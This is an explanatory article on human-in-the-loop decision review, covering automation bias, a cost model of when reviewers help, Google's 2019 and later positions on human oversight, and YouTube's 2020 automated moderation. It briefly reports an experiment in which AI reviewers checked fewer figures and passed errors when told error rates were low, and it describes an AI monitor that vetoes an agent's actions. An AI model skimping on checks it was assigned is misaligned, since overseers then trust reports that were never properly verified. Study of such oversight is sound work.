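# The human in the loop requirement: when a person must make the final decision

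## What a human in the loop is, and when the check helps

A human in the loop is a person who must approve an automated system's output before it takes effect. Laws, companies and armed forces often require one. A hospital may let software read a scan but leave the diagnosis to a doctor, and an army may let a computer pick out a target but require an officer to give the order to fire. The usual reason is that machines make mistakes and a person will catch some of them. How often the person does so varies a good deal from one setting to the next. A separate question is whether a person should make some decisions even when the check catches nothing, or makes the results worse.

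### Three arrangements

A bank, for example, might use a statistical model to judge loan applications. The model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, based on their income, debts and payment record, and recommends approval or refusal.

With a human in the loop, a loan officer receives the system's recommendation, and nothing happens until the officer signs. The signature is the final decision on whether the applicant gets the loan. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override. With a human on the loop, the system issues approvals and refusals itself, while the officer monitors them and can stop one before the money is paid out. Under full automation, the system issues decisions without anyone checking individual applications, though someone may review the monthly totals. A bank that lets refused customers request a review still runs full automation for everyone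 who doesn't request one.

The arrangements differ in what happens if the officer falls asleep. With the officer in the loop, applications pile up. With the officer on the loop, decisions keep going out unwatched. Under full automation, nothing changes because there is no officer.

None of this guarantees that the officer reads the file. An officer who signs every recommendation without reading it is rubber-stamping, so some laws count human involvement only when it is "meaningful".

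In machine learning, "a human in the loop" often means a person who labels data, such as an officer who goes through 5,000 old loan files and marks the sound ones so that the model can learn from them. The officer influences every later decision but doesn't approve any of them. Saxton (2026), in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, suspects that the phrase got its good reputation from this use and kept it when people applied it to weapons, where it may describe almost nothing. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes learning from deciding, and adds that nobody designed learning loops to provide oversight. One action can serve both purposes, since a company may record an officer's overrides and train the next model on them. But if a bank tells a regulator it has "a human in the loop" and means the labellers, it has not said that anyone looks at a refusal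 before it goes out.

### Where the idea comes from

The loop in "human in the loop" is a control loop. A sensor takes a reading, a controller compares it with a target, an actuator acts on the difference, and the sensor reads the result. A thermostat runs such a loop without a person, but a ship's steering loop can include a helmsman who watches a compass and turns a wheel. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the field's history from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases, and in the middle phase engineers were adapting their models to cover the whole closed loop, including the operator.

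Wilson and colleagues object that a loan decision has no loop of this kind, since a refusal does not normally come back as a new reading. Their objection to the word is fair, but the three arrangements still apply because they depend only on who has to act before the outcome takes effect.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out the classic scale for grading these arrangements in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control vehicles and mechanical arms at a distance. The scale has ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does the whole job. At level 2 the computer lists options, at level 3 it recommends one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the person may or may not carry out. At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the person approves. At level 6 it tells the person what it will do in time for them to stop it. From level 7 up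 the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in how much it tells the person afterwards. The bank's human in the loop is at level 5 or just below, the human on the loop is at level 6, and full automation is above that.

An experimental arm at MIT from the same years illustrates the middle of the scale. An operator could teach the arm to unscrew a nut, save the steps, and repeat them by pressing a button. The operator could take back control by pulling on the control stick or pressing stop. This works well for a nut and bolt because the operator can see the nut, knows what a loose one looks like, and was doing the job by hand a minute earlier. Problems start when those conditions no longer hold.

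Bainbridge (1983) examines that trouble in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on chemical plants and flight decks that researchers still cite. She argues that the designer regards the operator as unreliable and wants to remove them, so the designer automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection to which nobody may have given much thought. These are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

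A person who has to take over from an automated system may lack the skill to do it well. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people readily recall only what they use often, and they build up such knowledge only by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must step in at once has no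 time for that. The operator is also called in when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual.

Watching is no easier, since vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Plant managers tried to keep operators attentive by making them keep a log, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

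The next step in the argument matters most for the loan officer. The plant installed the computer because the operator's judgement was not good enough, yet the operator is now supposed to check the computer's decisions. If the computer weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, the operator cannot follow its working in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. When the two disagree, it is unclear whose answer should stand. In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge concludes that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". It follows that the most reliable systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

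Not all of this argument applies to a bank, because much of it rests on time pressure. Bainbridge grants that people working without that pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A loan officer with an hour per file could rework the case from scratch, but one with ninety seconds is in the same position as a control room operator. The point about losing skill applies to both officers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) likewise argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI agents (programs that carry out many steps by themselves) wears down the abilities needed to supervise them.

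### Why people miss a machine's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. An officer who sees a payslip that contradicts the model and signs anyway makes an error of commission. It is an error of omission if the officer never looks at the payslip because the model flagged nothing.

Workload and effort both affect how well people check automated output. *Complacency*, a close relative of automation bias, arises when other manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, according to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort, and when they already thought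 well of AI. If a bank officer can approve a recommendation with one click but must write a justification to override it, the form discourages the officer from catching errors.

It is less clear how large the bias is in working life. The review *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a stranger would reoffend. The four that did not find it all used experts on tasks from their own field, and when experts did show the bias on realistic tasks, it was much weaker. Training also seems to help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public switched from their own answer to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases, and West Point cadets in 3.9%. But the cadets were about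 as reluctant as anyone else to accept correct advice. A bank that wants good decisions needs reviewers who can both resist the machine's errors and accept its correct answers.

Errors are harder to catch when they are rare, even for experts working without a machine. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into a hospital screening service's normal work, spreading them over nine months so that cancers stayed at about 1% of what the fourteen radiologists saw. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 images in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the fifteen cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The stakes also differed, since nobody's treatment depended on the laboratory reading,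 but one would expect that to make the radiologists less careful, so it probably doesn't explain why they did better in the laboratory.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets grew rare, people demanded more evidence before saying that one was present, but their ability to tell a target from a non-target hardly changed, so tired eyes are not the main explanation for the misses. They usually raised fewer false alarms too, as the radiologists did (20% against 27%, a difference that could be chance). Small studies reported the largest shifts, so the pooled figure is probably too high, but the direction is very consistent. Attempts to train or design the effect away have mostly had little success, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

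The X-ray result may not apply to loan files, because the shift is larger when people learn after each case whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues report that earlier experiments found the reverse in sorting tasks without that feedback: as a category becomes rare, people stretch it to include cases they would once have left out. Loan officers get little feedback, since an applicant whom the bank refused never gets the chance to repay. An officer whose model is nearly always right may therefore stop noticing its errors or start to see errors that aren't there.

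### The arithmetic of review

Whether the officer helps depends on six quantities. Let $p$ be the system's error rate, the share of its recommendations that are wrong. Let $d$ be the catch rate, the share of those errors that the officer notices and corrects, and let $f$ be the false override rate, the share of correct recommendations that the officer wrongly changes. Let $H$ be the harm from an uncorrected error, $H'$ the harm from a wrong override, and $c$ the cost of one review.

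For an average application, the system is wrong with probability $p$ and the officer then puts it right with probability $d$, so review prevents harm worth $p \cdot d \cdot H$. The system is right with probability $1-p$ and the officer then spoils the decision with probability $f$, so review causes harm worth $(1-p) \cdot f \cdot H'$. The officer's time costs $c$ either way. Review pays when

$$p \cdot d \cdot H > (1-p) \cdot f \cdot H' + c.$$

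Suppose the bank handles 10,000 applications and the model gets 5% of them wrong, which is 500 mistakes. The officer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly changes 2% of the correct recommendations. That means the officer corrects 300 mistakes, misses 200, and wrongly changes 190 of the 9,500 correct recommendations. The bank ends up with 390 wrong decisions instead of 500.

Now the bank buys a better model, one that errs 1% of the time, and keeps the same officer, who checks decisions exactly as well as before. In 10,000 decisions, the model makes 100 mistakes. The officer corrects 60 of them but wrongly changes 198 of the 9,900 correct decisions. That leaves 238 wrong decisions, more than double the 100 the model would have made alone.

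| System's error rate | Errors without review | Caught | Left standing | Wrong overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| 3.2% | 323 | 194 | 129 | 194 | 323 |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 198 | 238 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 4 | 200 | 204 |

If the two harms are equal and review is free, the condition simplifies to $p \cdot d > (1-p) \cdot f$, and the break-even error rate is $p = f/(d+f)$, which here is 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2%. Below that rate, the officer introduces more errors than they correct. As the model approaches perfection, the total settles near 200 errors, all introduced by the officer. For the officer to help when the model's error rate is 1%, the false override rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.6%.

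Put more simply, if harms are equal and review is free, the officer helps when more than half of the overrides are right. A bank could check this against its own records. When the model's error rate is 5%, the officer makes 490 overrides, and 300 are right. When it is 1%, the officer makes 258, and 60 are right. The number of overrides alone does not show which situation a bank is in, and a high number can look like diligence in either.

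The cost of review and unequal harms change the break-even error rate. If every wrong decision costs £1,000 and a review costs £5, it rises from 3.2% to 4.0%. If review is free but an error left standing does ten times the harm of a wrong override, it falls to about 0.3%, and the officer is worth having at an error rate of 1% after all. Whoever sets $H$ must also choose whose harm to count. A bank that counts only its own losses will put a lower figure on wrongly refusing a creditworthy applicant than the applicant would.

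*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads figures off financial documents, gives a version of this rule. It uses one loss $L$ for any error and a single rate $r$ of errors remaining after review. Review then beats immediate acceptance only if the chance that the machine is right is below $1 - r - c/L$. The two conditions are the same when $r = p(1-d) + (1-p)f$ and $H = H' = L$. Splitting $r$ into its parts shows why it doesn't fall to zero as the machine improves.

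*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that sending a group of cases to a human reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on that group. A reviewer who is less accurate than the model overall may still be more accurate on the hard cases, which is why threshold review sends a person only the cases where the model's confidence is low.

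The evidence fits the arithmetic fairly well. Wilson and colleagues report a survey by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI made decisions together. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding the person lowered performance when the AI was the better one, but otherwise the pair did better than either alone.

### What the formula leaves out

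The formula treats $d$ and $f$ as fixed, but both change with circumstances. Suppose that at the 1% error rate the officer has grown used to a reliable model, and the catch rate has dropped from 60% to 40%. The total rises from 238 wrong decisions to 258. If the officer has also become slower to object in general, and the false override rate has halved to 1%, the total is 159, which is still more than the 100 errors the model makes alone. Approval fatigue, the fall in attention that comes from answering many harmless requests, also lowers both rates. An exhausted officer drifts toward $d = f = 0$, where review changes nothing but still costs $c$ each time.

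Catching errors also takes time, and a reviewer chooses how much to spend. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an existing error within $V$ minutes is $1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find one. If $\kappa$ is five minutes, catching 60% of errors takes about four and a half minutes per file, and catching 90% takes eleven and a half. Although the reviewer in this model never spoils a correct answer ($f$ is zero), checking isn't worth the time when the error rate is low enough. The threshold is about 0.85% if a missed error takes ten hours to sort out later and an error found on the spot takes ten minutes. A reviewer who trusts the machine too much checks less, finishes sooner and lets more errors through. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, so the results are at best a hint about people. When the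 instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

The same paper also gives a reason not to drop review too soon. Nobody knows $p$ without checking, and to be 95% confident that a system errs less than 0.85% of the time, a bank would need to audit 352 cases in a row without finding an error. Even a bank with good reason to stop reviewing every application therefore needs people to keep examining a sample properly.

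The formula multiplies a typical harm by a frequency, which suits 10,000 similar loans but can mislead when one error does far more harm than the rest. By the earlier count, review at the 1% error rate adds 138 wrong decisions, which lose the bank £138,000 at £1,000 each. But if one of the model's 100 errors is a misplaced decimal point that will cost £1 million, and the officer has a 60% chance of spotting it, review saves about £600,000 on average in that case alone and becomes worthwhile. The formula still holds if $H$ is the true average harm, but that average then depends on an event the bank may never have seen. The result also depends on whether the officer's catch rate for ordinary errors applies to a strange one. The rate might be much higher, since a £3 million car loan would look odd to anybody, or much lower, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. Errors can also come in batches. If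 a software fault makes the model refuse everyone from one town, an officer who notices the pattern can stop the whole run, a benefit the formula leaves out because it treats each application separately.

Finally, some reasons for a human have nothing to do with errors. An applicant may want to put a case to someone who can understand it, or to have any refusal come from someone who can answer for it. Bainbridge listed, among the reasons that people would stay in automated plants, that "the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component". $p$, $d$ and $f$ do not include such reasons, and no improvement in the model removes them. The arithmetic can still show the consequences of acting on them. At an error rate of 1%, a bank that keeps its loan officer on principle pays the officer's wages and makes 138 more wrong decisions in every 10,000. Someone who defends the principle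 has to think that its value to the applicants, including those 138, justifies both the wages and the extra errors.

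## Google's 2019 argument that some decisions need a human whatever the accuracy

In *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*, a white paper from January 2019, Google asked governments for clearer guidance on five subjects, including how people and AI systems should share decisions. It argued that a human reviewer often fails to make a system safer, but that society will still want a human to make some final decisions, however accurate the machine becomes.

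Google used "human in the loop" for any largely automated system with people at one or more points in its decision process. The term covers both a loan officer who signs each application and a colleague who only watches approvals go out. The claim about final decisions is narrower, because only the officer makes one.

### Why Google called the fail-safe a fallacy

Google wrote that safety is one of the main reasons people give for wanting a human in the loop, because they expect the human to catch the machine's mistakes, but that "in many instances this is a fallacy". Its first reason is that an organisation can rarely have a person check every recommendation. It uses threshold review instead, where the person sees only the recommendations the system is less confident about, and so never sees the mistakes it made with confidence.

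Suppose the bank whose model gets 500 of 10,000 applications wrong sends its officer the 1,000 applications on which the model's confidence is lowest, and these include 300 of the errors. Even a perfect officer would not correct the other 200, because they would never see them. An officer who catches 60% of the errors they see corrects 180, which is 36% of all 500.

The officer is a poor fail-safe, but threshold review may still be the bank's best option. An officer who checks only a tenth of the files sees 700 correct recommendations and, at a false override rate of 2%, wrongly overrides 14 of them. The bank ends up with 334 wrong decisions, compared with 390 when the same officer reviewed every file, because the officer has fewer chances to overturn a correct recommendation. The advantage disappears if the officer catches only 40% of the errors in the doubtful files, which brings the total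 to 394.

Google's other reason was that reviewers may overrate their own abilities, or develop automation bias after working for a long time with a system that rarely errs. Incentives make this worse, because reporting a problem takes time and a false alarm is embarrassing. People can also be more biased than a well-tested system, in which case their review may make decisions less fair.

Google suggested three remedies for inattentive reviewers but gave no results for any of them. The most thorough is to hide the system's recommendation until the reviewer has reached a conclusion. The reviewer then can't rely on the recommendation, but has to do the whole job alone, which uses up much of the time the system was supposed to save. Somebody must also decide whose answer stands when the reviewer and the system disagree.

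A quota of queries makes reviewers object to something whether or not anything is wrong. If the bank's model errs in 100 of 10,000 cases and the quota is 300 queries, at least 200 will concern correct recommendations. That does little harm if a query only sends the file to a colleague for a second look, but if it reverses the decision, the quota creates more errors than the model did. The remaining remedy, a bounty for each error found, compensates reviewers for the lost time and the embarrassment. But the bank has to know the right answer before it pays the bounty, and it seldom knows this for applicants it refused.

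Some of Google's advice reflects a concern similar to Bainbridge's about fading skills. The company recommended keeping roles fluid between people and machines, especially where safety is at stake, so that people stay able to do the work and confident enough to challenge the machine. Permanent delegation makes people less watchful, which Google thought might be acceptable where a malfunction would do little harm and other safeguards exist. It also warned that staff may assume alarms are wrong if they go off too often, and may resent and try to sabotage systems that managers introduce without consulting them.

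### What the operator knows and controls

A reviewer's chance of catching an error also depends on how the employer defines the job. Google sketched a scale for describing that job, with a baseline of 0 and three levels above it. It graded the operator's knowledge of the system, input to it and control over it.

| Level | Awareness | Input | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Knows the system's purpose and sees what goes in and comes out | None directly | None |
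| 1 | Understands in general how it works and what commonly causes mistakes | Can adjust the initial inputs | Can choose beforehand whether to use the system |
| 2 | Understands it in detail, with expert training and tools for spotting problems | Also knows which factors most influence the outcome | Can also reject an output |
| 3 | Can also investigate individual cases after the event | Can also change the weight of each factor | Can also set limits on what the system may do |

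A loan officer needs at least level 2 control to make a final decision, since at level 1 they can only decide whether to use the model. But a bank could let its officer reject any recommendation without telling them how the model works or where it tends to go wrong, leaving them with the authority to make the final decision but little idea of when to overrule the model.

At level 3, the operator instead decides a whole class of cases in advance. Google's example was a shop that tells its system never to refuse a low-value return from a customer who has been loyal for five years and is in good standing. Such a rule isn't subject to fatigue, and nobody has to look at the individual returns, but it helps only the customers its writers thought of.

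Google also believed that consumers should always be able to avoid dealing with an AI system, even if they lose the benefits of the service. Companies have less freedom to switch a system off, because doing so could cause accidents if the system monitors for danger. For those cases, Google wanted a backup plan and a clear approval process in place beforehand.

### The decisions Google would leave to people

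Google argued that a human reviewer is often not a reliable safeguard, but it predicted that society will probably always reserve the final decision for a person in some sensitive contexts, "no matter how accurate an AI system is" or how much time and money it saves. The company urged regulators to work with civil society to identify what distinguishes these decisions in each sector, and it suggested four factors to consider.

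Google's broadest consideration is whether the decision materially affects someone's life. Its examples included credit, housing, education, medical treatment and criminal guilt, where a bad decision may do irreversible harm. Google wrote that leaving such decisions entirely to machines "may fairly be seen as an affront to human dignity", and that giving people the impression of doing so may be seen the same way, even if that impression is false.

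It also matters whether someone could lose a benefit they already have. If a system recommends reducing an existing customer's service, Google advised having a person review the recommendation before it takes effect, where feasible. This factor can conflict with the previous one. A first-time borrower has no existing loan to lose, which suggests less need for a human, but credit is on the list of decisions that affect a life. Google didn't say which factor should count for more.

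Being able to contest a decision matters because, according to Google, people tend to worry far less about how an organisation reached it if they can get a meaningful human review. The last factor is whether the decision touches human rights or the foundations of society. In a close election, officials often do the recount by hand. Google wrote that a criminal court should never delegate the final decision on guilt or punishment to an AI system, even one that might reduce bias. It also worried about machines that replace contact between doctors and patients instead of supporting it.

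Google suggested two red lines for governments, under which people would always be "meaningfully involved" in legal judgments of criminality and in certain life-altering decisions about medical treatment. The medical line is weaker, since Google didn't specify which treatments it meant and said only that "some" had objected to purely automated medical decisions on grounds of dignity. It insisted that a person make the final decision in criminal trials, but not in medical treatment.

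Google also argued that delegating a decision to a machine is not bad, even when the stakes are high, so long as people have a meaningful choice about doing so and can change their minds. A patient who opts for an automated diagnosis might meet that condition, but a defendant can't because defendants don't choose to be tried.

### Does the argument hold?

The two claims are compatible. Google denied that a human reliably makes a system safer, and said that people will want one for other reasons. But it also acknowledged that safety is one of the main reasons people give. Some of today's demand for a human therefore rests on a belief that Google considered mistaken, and that part of the demand might shrink as machines improve or as people learn how little reviewers catch. Google's prediction is about the people who would still want a human after that.

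Google cited no survey in support of the prediction. Two sources it cited in other chapters suggest that such wishes can change. One is a 2015 piece from the American broadcaster NPR titled "Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism". Hardly anyone now wants an operator in a lift. The other is a 2014 study by Dietvorst and others, whose title says that people "Erroneously Avoid Algorithms after Seeing Them Err". If seeing errors puts people off, they may come to accept a system whose errors they almost never see, at least until one is reported in the news. Neither example tells us much about criminal trials, though, and lift operators did not have to judge their passengers.

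An opinion poll could test the prediction only if it separated the wish for a human from the fear of mistakes. Someone who prefers a judge to a computer may expect the computer to get more cases wrong. Pollsters would have to tell respondents that the computer convicts fewer innocent people than the judge does, and then count how many still choose the judge. They would also have to say how long each decision takes. A person claiming a welfare benefit may prefer a human decision in the abstract, but feel differently if it takes four months and the machine takes a minute. A poll that mentions neither accuracy nor delay can show only that people dislike automation, which is a weaker claim than Google's.

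The prediction is also hard to refute, because Google said only that *some* decisions would always need a human, however accurate the system. It would be right even if murder trials were the only example left, so it is not much use to a regulator who has to decide whether loan decisions need a human.

Unlike the prediction, the red lines are moral judgements. If most people came to prefer a verdict from a machine, the prediction would be wrong about criminal trials, but that wouldn't affect whether Google was right that courts should never delegate decisions about guilt. A large majority in favour of human judges wouldn't settle that question either. Google discussed both what society will want and what governments should require, but didn't say how one supports the other.

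Some of its reasons for involving people also depended on what machines could do in 2019. Google wrote that machines lacked common sense and needed detailed instructions for new tasks. Such reasons weaken as the technology improves, and by 2026 Google was introducing an agent that carries out complex tasks on the web. Google also argued in 2019 that machines will never bring "genuine humanity" to their dealings with people, however well they fake it. Only a reason like this, which better performance cannot remove, can support requiring a human decision no matter how accurate the machine is.

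Dignity is the most plausible of Google's reasons for requiring a human regardless of accuracy, and later debates about judges and risk scores develop it much further. But Google weakened the argument by counting even the impression of full automation as an affront. If the impression causes the harm, a bank could prevent it by having an officer sign every refusal without reading it. If dignity requires a person to consider the case, Google's points about inattentive reviewers also apply to its red lines, because a judge who has seen the machine's answer is as open to automation bias as anyone else.

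Google conceded that making every life-affecting decision by hand would be inefficient, and "untenable" if people are to get timely answers. So it can't have meant that a person should decide every credit or housing case. Its other factors suggest arrangements that take less human work. Suppose the bank's model refuses 2,000 of 10,000 applicants. An officer who reviews only the refusals does a fifth of the work, and nobody is turned down without a human decision, though wrong approvals go through unreviewed. If the officer reviews only contested refusals, and one in twenty refused applicants contests, that leaves 100 files. The other 1,900 people get their final decision from the model, including any who didn't know they could ask for a review. Google called for "a pragmatic balance" but didn't say what that balance was.

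### What Google said and did later

Google returned to the subject in *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, an undated set of twelve recommendations for regulators. The machine-learning software company Weights & Biases treated it as newly released in an April 2023 post on its website, *Googles New AI Regulation Recommendations*. Google may have written it earlier, since its examples include a celebrity-recognition tool and neural networks in aviation but no chatbots. *A shared agenda for responsible AI progress*, which Google also published around April 2023, repeats the first five recommendations almost word for word but leaves out the one on human oversight.

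In recommendation 12, Google told regulators to "be wary of over-reliance on human oversight as a solution to AI issues". It accepted that a person should perhaps review the output of a system for critical medical diagnosis when time isn't pressing. It warned that elsewhere mandatory review could slow a service down, expose private data to more people, or lower accuracy if the reviewers lack expertise. In the worst case, it could endanger people by delaying an automatic safety override. Google also wanted time limits on appeals and thorough training for reviewers. Its advice on assessing risk added that more human control doesn't always reduce risk, since the human may be biased, tired or drunk.

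Much of recommendation 12 repeats the sceptical half of the 2019 white paper, in places word for word. It omits the red lines, any mention of dignity, and the prediction that society will want a human regardless of accuracy. Google's attitude to public preferences also seems to have shifted. In 2019 it treated the wish for a human as something for regulators to accommodate. In the later recommendations it noted people's "natural tendency to be more forgiving of mistakes made by a human" and proposed equal standards for people and machines to help offset it.

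The omission doesn't prove that Google changed its mind, since a company can warn against careless mandates and still support a few firm ones. Still, Weights & Biases pointed out that Google is a major player in the industry and that its recommendations may serve its business interests. A company that sells automation gains from fewer review requirements. But the risks Google listed are real, and the arithmetic of review supports its point about accuracy.

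Google's rules for its users changed in a similar way. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023), last modified on 14 March of that year, prohibited "making automated decisions in domains that affect material or individual rights or well-being". It gave finance, law, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance and social welfare as examples, and did not mention human supervision. The *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), dated 17 December, lists the same seven fields but prohibits automated decisions there only if they have "a material detrimental impact on individual rights" and are made "without human supervision". A lender may therefore use Google's models to automate refusals as long as a person supervises.

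Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the update added no new policies and didn't change enforcement. If so, Google had never enforced the 2023 wording as a complete ban, and the new text only made the existing practice explicit. The policy does not define supervision. An officer who signs each refusal supervises the system, but a manager who looks at a weekly total arguably does too. By Google's own reasoning in 2019, even the officer may catch few errors, and the manager would not see individual refusals at all. Read literally, the clause doesn't even require a human to decide criminal guilt, although few people would expect to find that rule in a company's terms of use.

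Google's general principles were vague on this point from the start. The original 2018 version, reprinted in Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), promised "appropriate human direction and control" along with opportunities for feedback, explanation and appeal. In February 2025 Google replaced it with principles grouped under bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google explained in *Responsible AI* that billions of people now used AI and that countries were competing to lead in it. The new text promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, and drops the list of applications that Google would not pursue, which included weapons.

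Someone who controls a system can change what it does, whereas someone who oversees it may only watch. The new sentence also mentions feedback but not appeal, though in 2019 Google thought the possibility of human review did a lot to ease people's concerns. The importance of the wording is easy to overstate, because both versions depend on the word "appropriate" and neither identifies a decision that a person must make.

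Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, does identify some, in shopping and social media. Google was introducing an agent in its Chrome browser that can carry out tasks with many steps but needs the user's confirmation before it buys something, posts on social media or uses login credentials. A separate AI model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews the agent's proposed actions and vetoes any that don't match what the user wanted. Google set no accuracy at which the confirmations would stop, and it explained them as a way to give users "transparency and control", which resembles its 2019 position. But the confirmations are also part of a security framework, as the kind of fail-safe that Google had doubted. A user who confirms a dozen purchases a day may well stop reading the requests. Still, the user is spending their own money and so has more reason to pay attention than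 a loan officer, who loses nothing by approving a mistaken refusal.

In the same report, Google described a system that acts without such a confirmation. In Nigeria, the United Nations and the government set up a flood programme whose trigger combines Google's forecasts with national data. When it predicts a flood, the system automatically starts measures such as distributing aid and preparing shelters. Its first activation, in 2025, relied on the national data. These decisions affect people's lives as much as a loan does, but here the factors from 2019 favour automation. The aid is a new benefit, so a false alarm wastes supplies but takes nothing away from the recipients, while waiting for someone's approval could delay help until after the flood.

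## YouTube in 2020, when most human review was withdrawn

In a 2019 white paper, Google used YouTube as an example of how people and machines can share decisions. Fourteen months later, YouTube's reviewers were sent home because of the pandemic, and software began removing videos that a person would normally have checked first. YouTube kept publishing figures on removals and appeals, which give some idea of what the reviewers had contributed.

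### How YouTube divided the work

Content moderation means finding posts that break a site's rules and removing or restricting them. At YouTube, software and users flagged suspect videos, and reviewers around the world decided what to do with them. Software also blocked exact copies of videos YouTube had already removed. Google wrote in the white paper that AI still made many errors when a decision depended on context. In Google's view, having a person decide kept the company accountable and showed where the software went wrong, so that engineers could improve it.

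From July to September 2018, YouTube removed 7.8 million videos. Software had flagged 81% of them first, and 74% of those had no views when they were removed. Early removal was a large part of the appeal of machine flagging. At the beginning of 2017, only 8% of the videos that YouTube removed for violent extremism had fewer than ten views, according to Google (2018). YouTube began using the software in June 2017, and within a year the share was above half. Google said that the software led to more people reviewing videos, because people had to judge what it flagged. The company planned to have 10,000 people working on harmful content by the end of 2018.

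These reviewers were in the loop only for removals. A video goes live without anyone's approval, and a reviewer looks at it only if software or a user flags it. Reviewing every video would be impractical because users upload more than 500 hours of video a minute, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), and watching all of it once would take 90,000 people working eight hours a day.

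### The switch to software

In March 2020 YouTube announced that software would temporarily start removing some videos without human review. Facebook and Twitter also turned to automation, and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warned that moderation might be "a little less effective" for a while (Michigan Public, 2020). York and McSherry (2020), two campaigners at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, demanded that automated moderation be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal.

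YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*, a post from August 2020, describes two options the company had. It could remove only what its few remaining reviewers had time to check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. Or it could let software remove anything suspicious, including some harmless videos. YouTube chose the second option and gave the safety of its community as the reason. Mistaken removals are also easier to correct than missed harmful videos, because YouTube can restore a video on appeal but can't undo the viewing of a terrorist video.

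YouTube accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety in particular, and removals there more than tripled. The harmless videos it lost included some of dares and challenges. To limit the damage, YouTube put extra staff on appeals. It also issued no strike for a removal without human review unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. (Three strikes in 90 days close a channel.)

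| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Reinstated on appeal | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reinstated as share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% | 0.7% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% | 1.4% |
| Probably July–September 2024 | 9.1 million | 369,000 | 46,000 | 13% | 0.5% |

The 2020 removal figures come from Tubefilter (2020). The appeal and reinstatement figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. The last row, from Google's *Transparency Report*, covers a later quarter when reviewers were at work.

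By September 2020 YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that the machines couldn't be as precise as people. He added that people tend to make more nuanced decisions about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment, according to a copy of the article posted by Low (2020).

### What the figures can show

YouTube wrote in its post that removals had more than doubled from the previous quarter, but they had risen 87%. They were only 27% higher than in the same months of 2019, when YouTube removed 8,988,500 videos according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter*. Removals were low in the first quarter of 2020, and the new arrangement was already in place for the last two weeks of that quarter.

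A more serious difficulty is that YouTube withdrew reviewers and, at the same time, lowered the level of suspicion at which it removed a video. If it had withdrawn the same reviewers but let software remove only the most obvious violations, removals would have fallen, successful appeals would probably have fallen too, and the same statistics would have made moderation look more accurate without people. The extra wrongful removals therefore reflect how YouTube chose to handle doubtful videos when nobody was there to judge them, rather than how much worse software is than a person at the same task.

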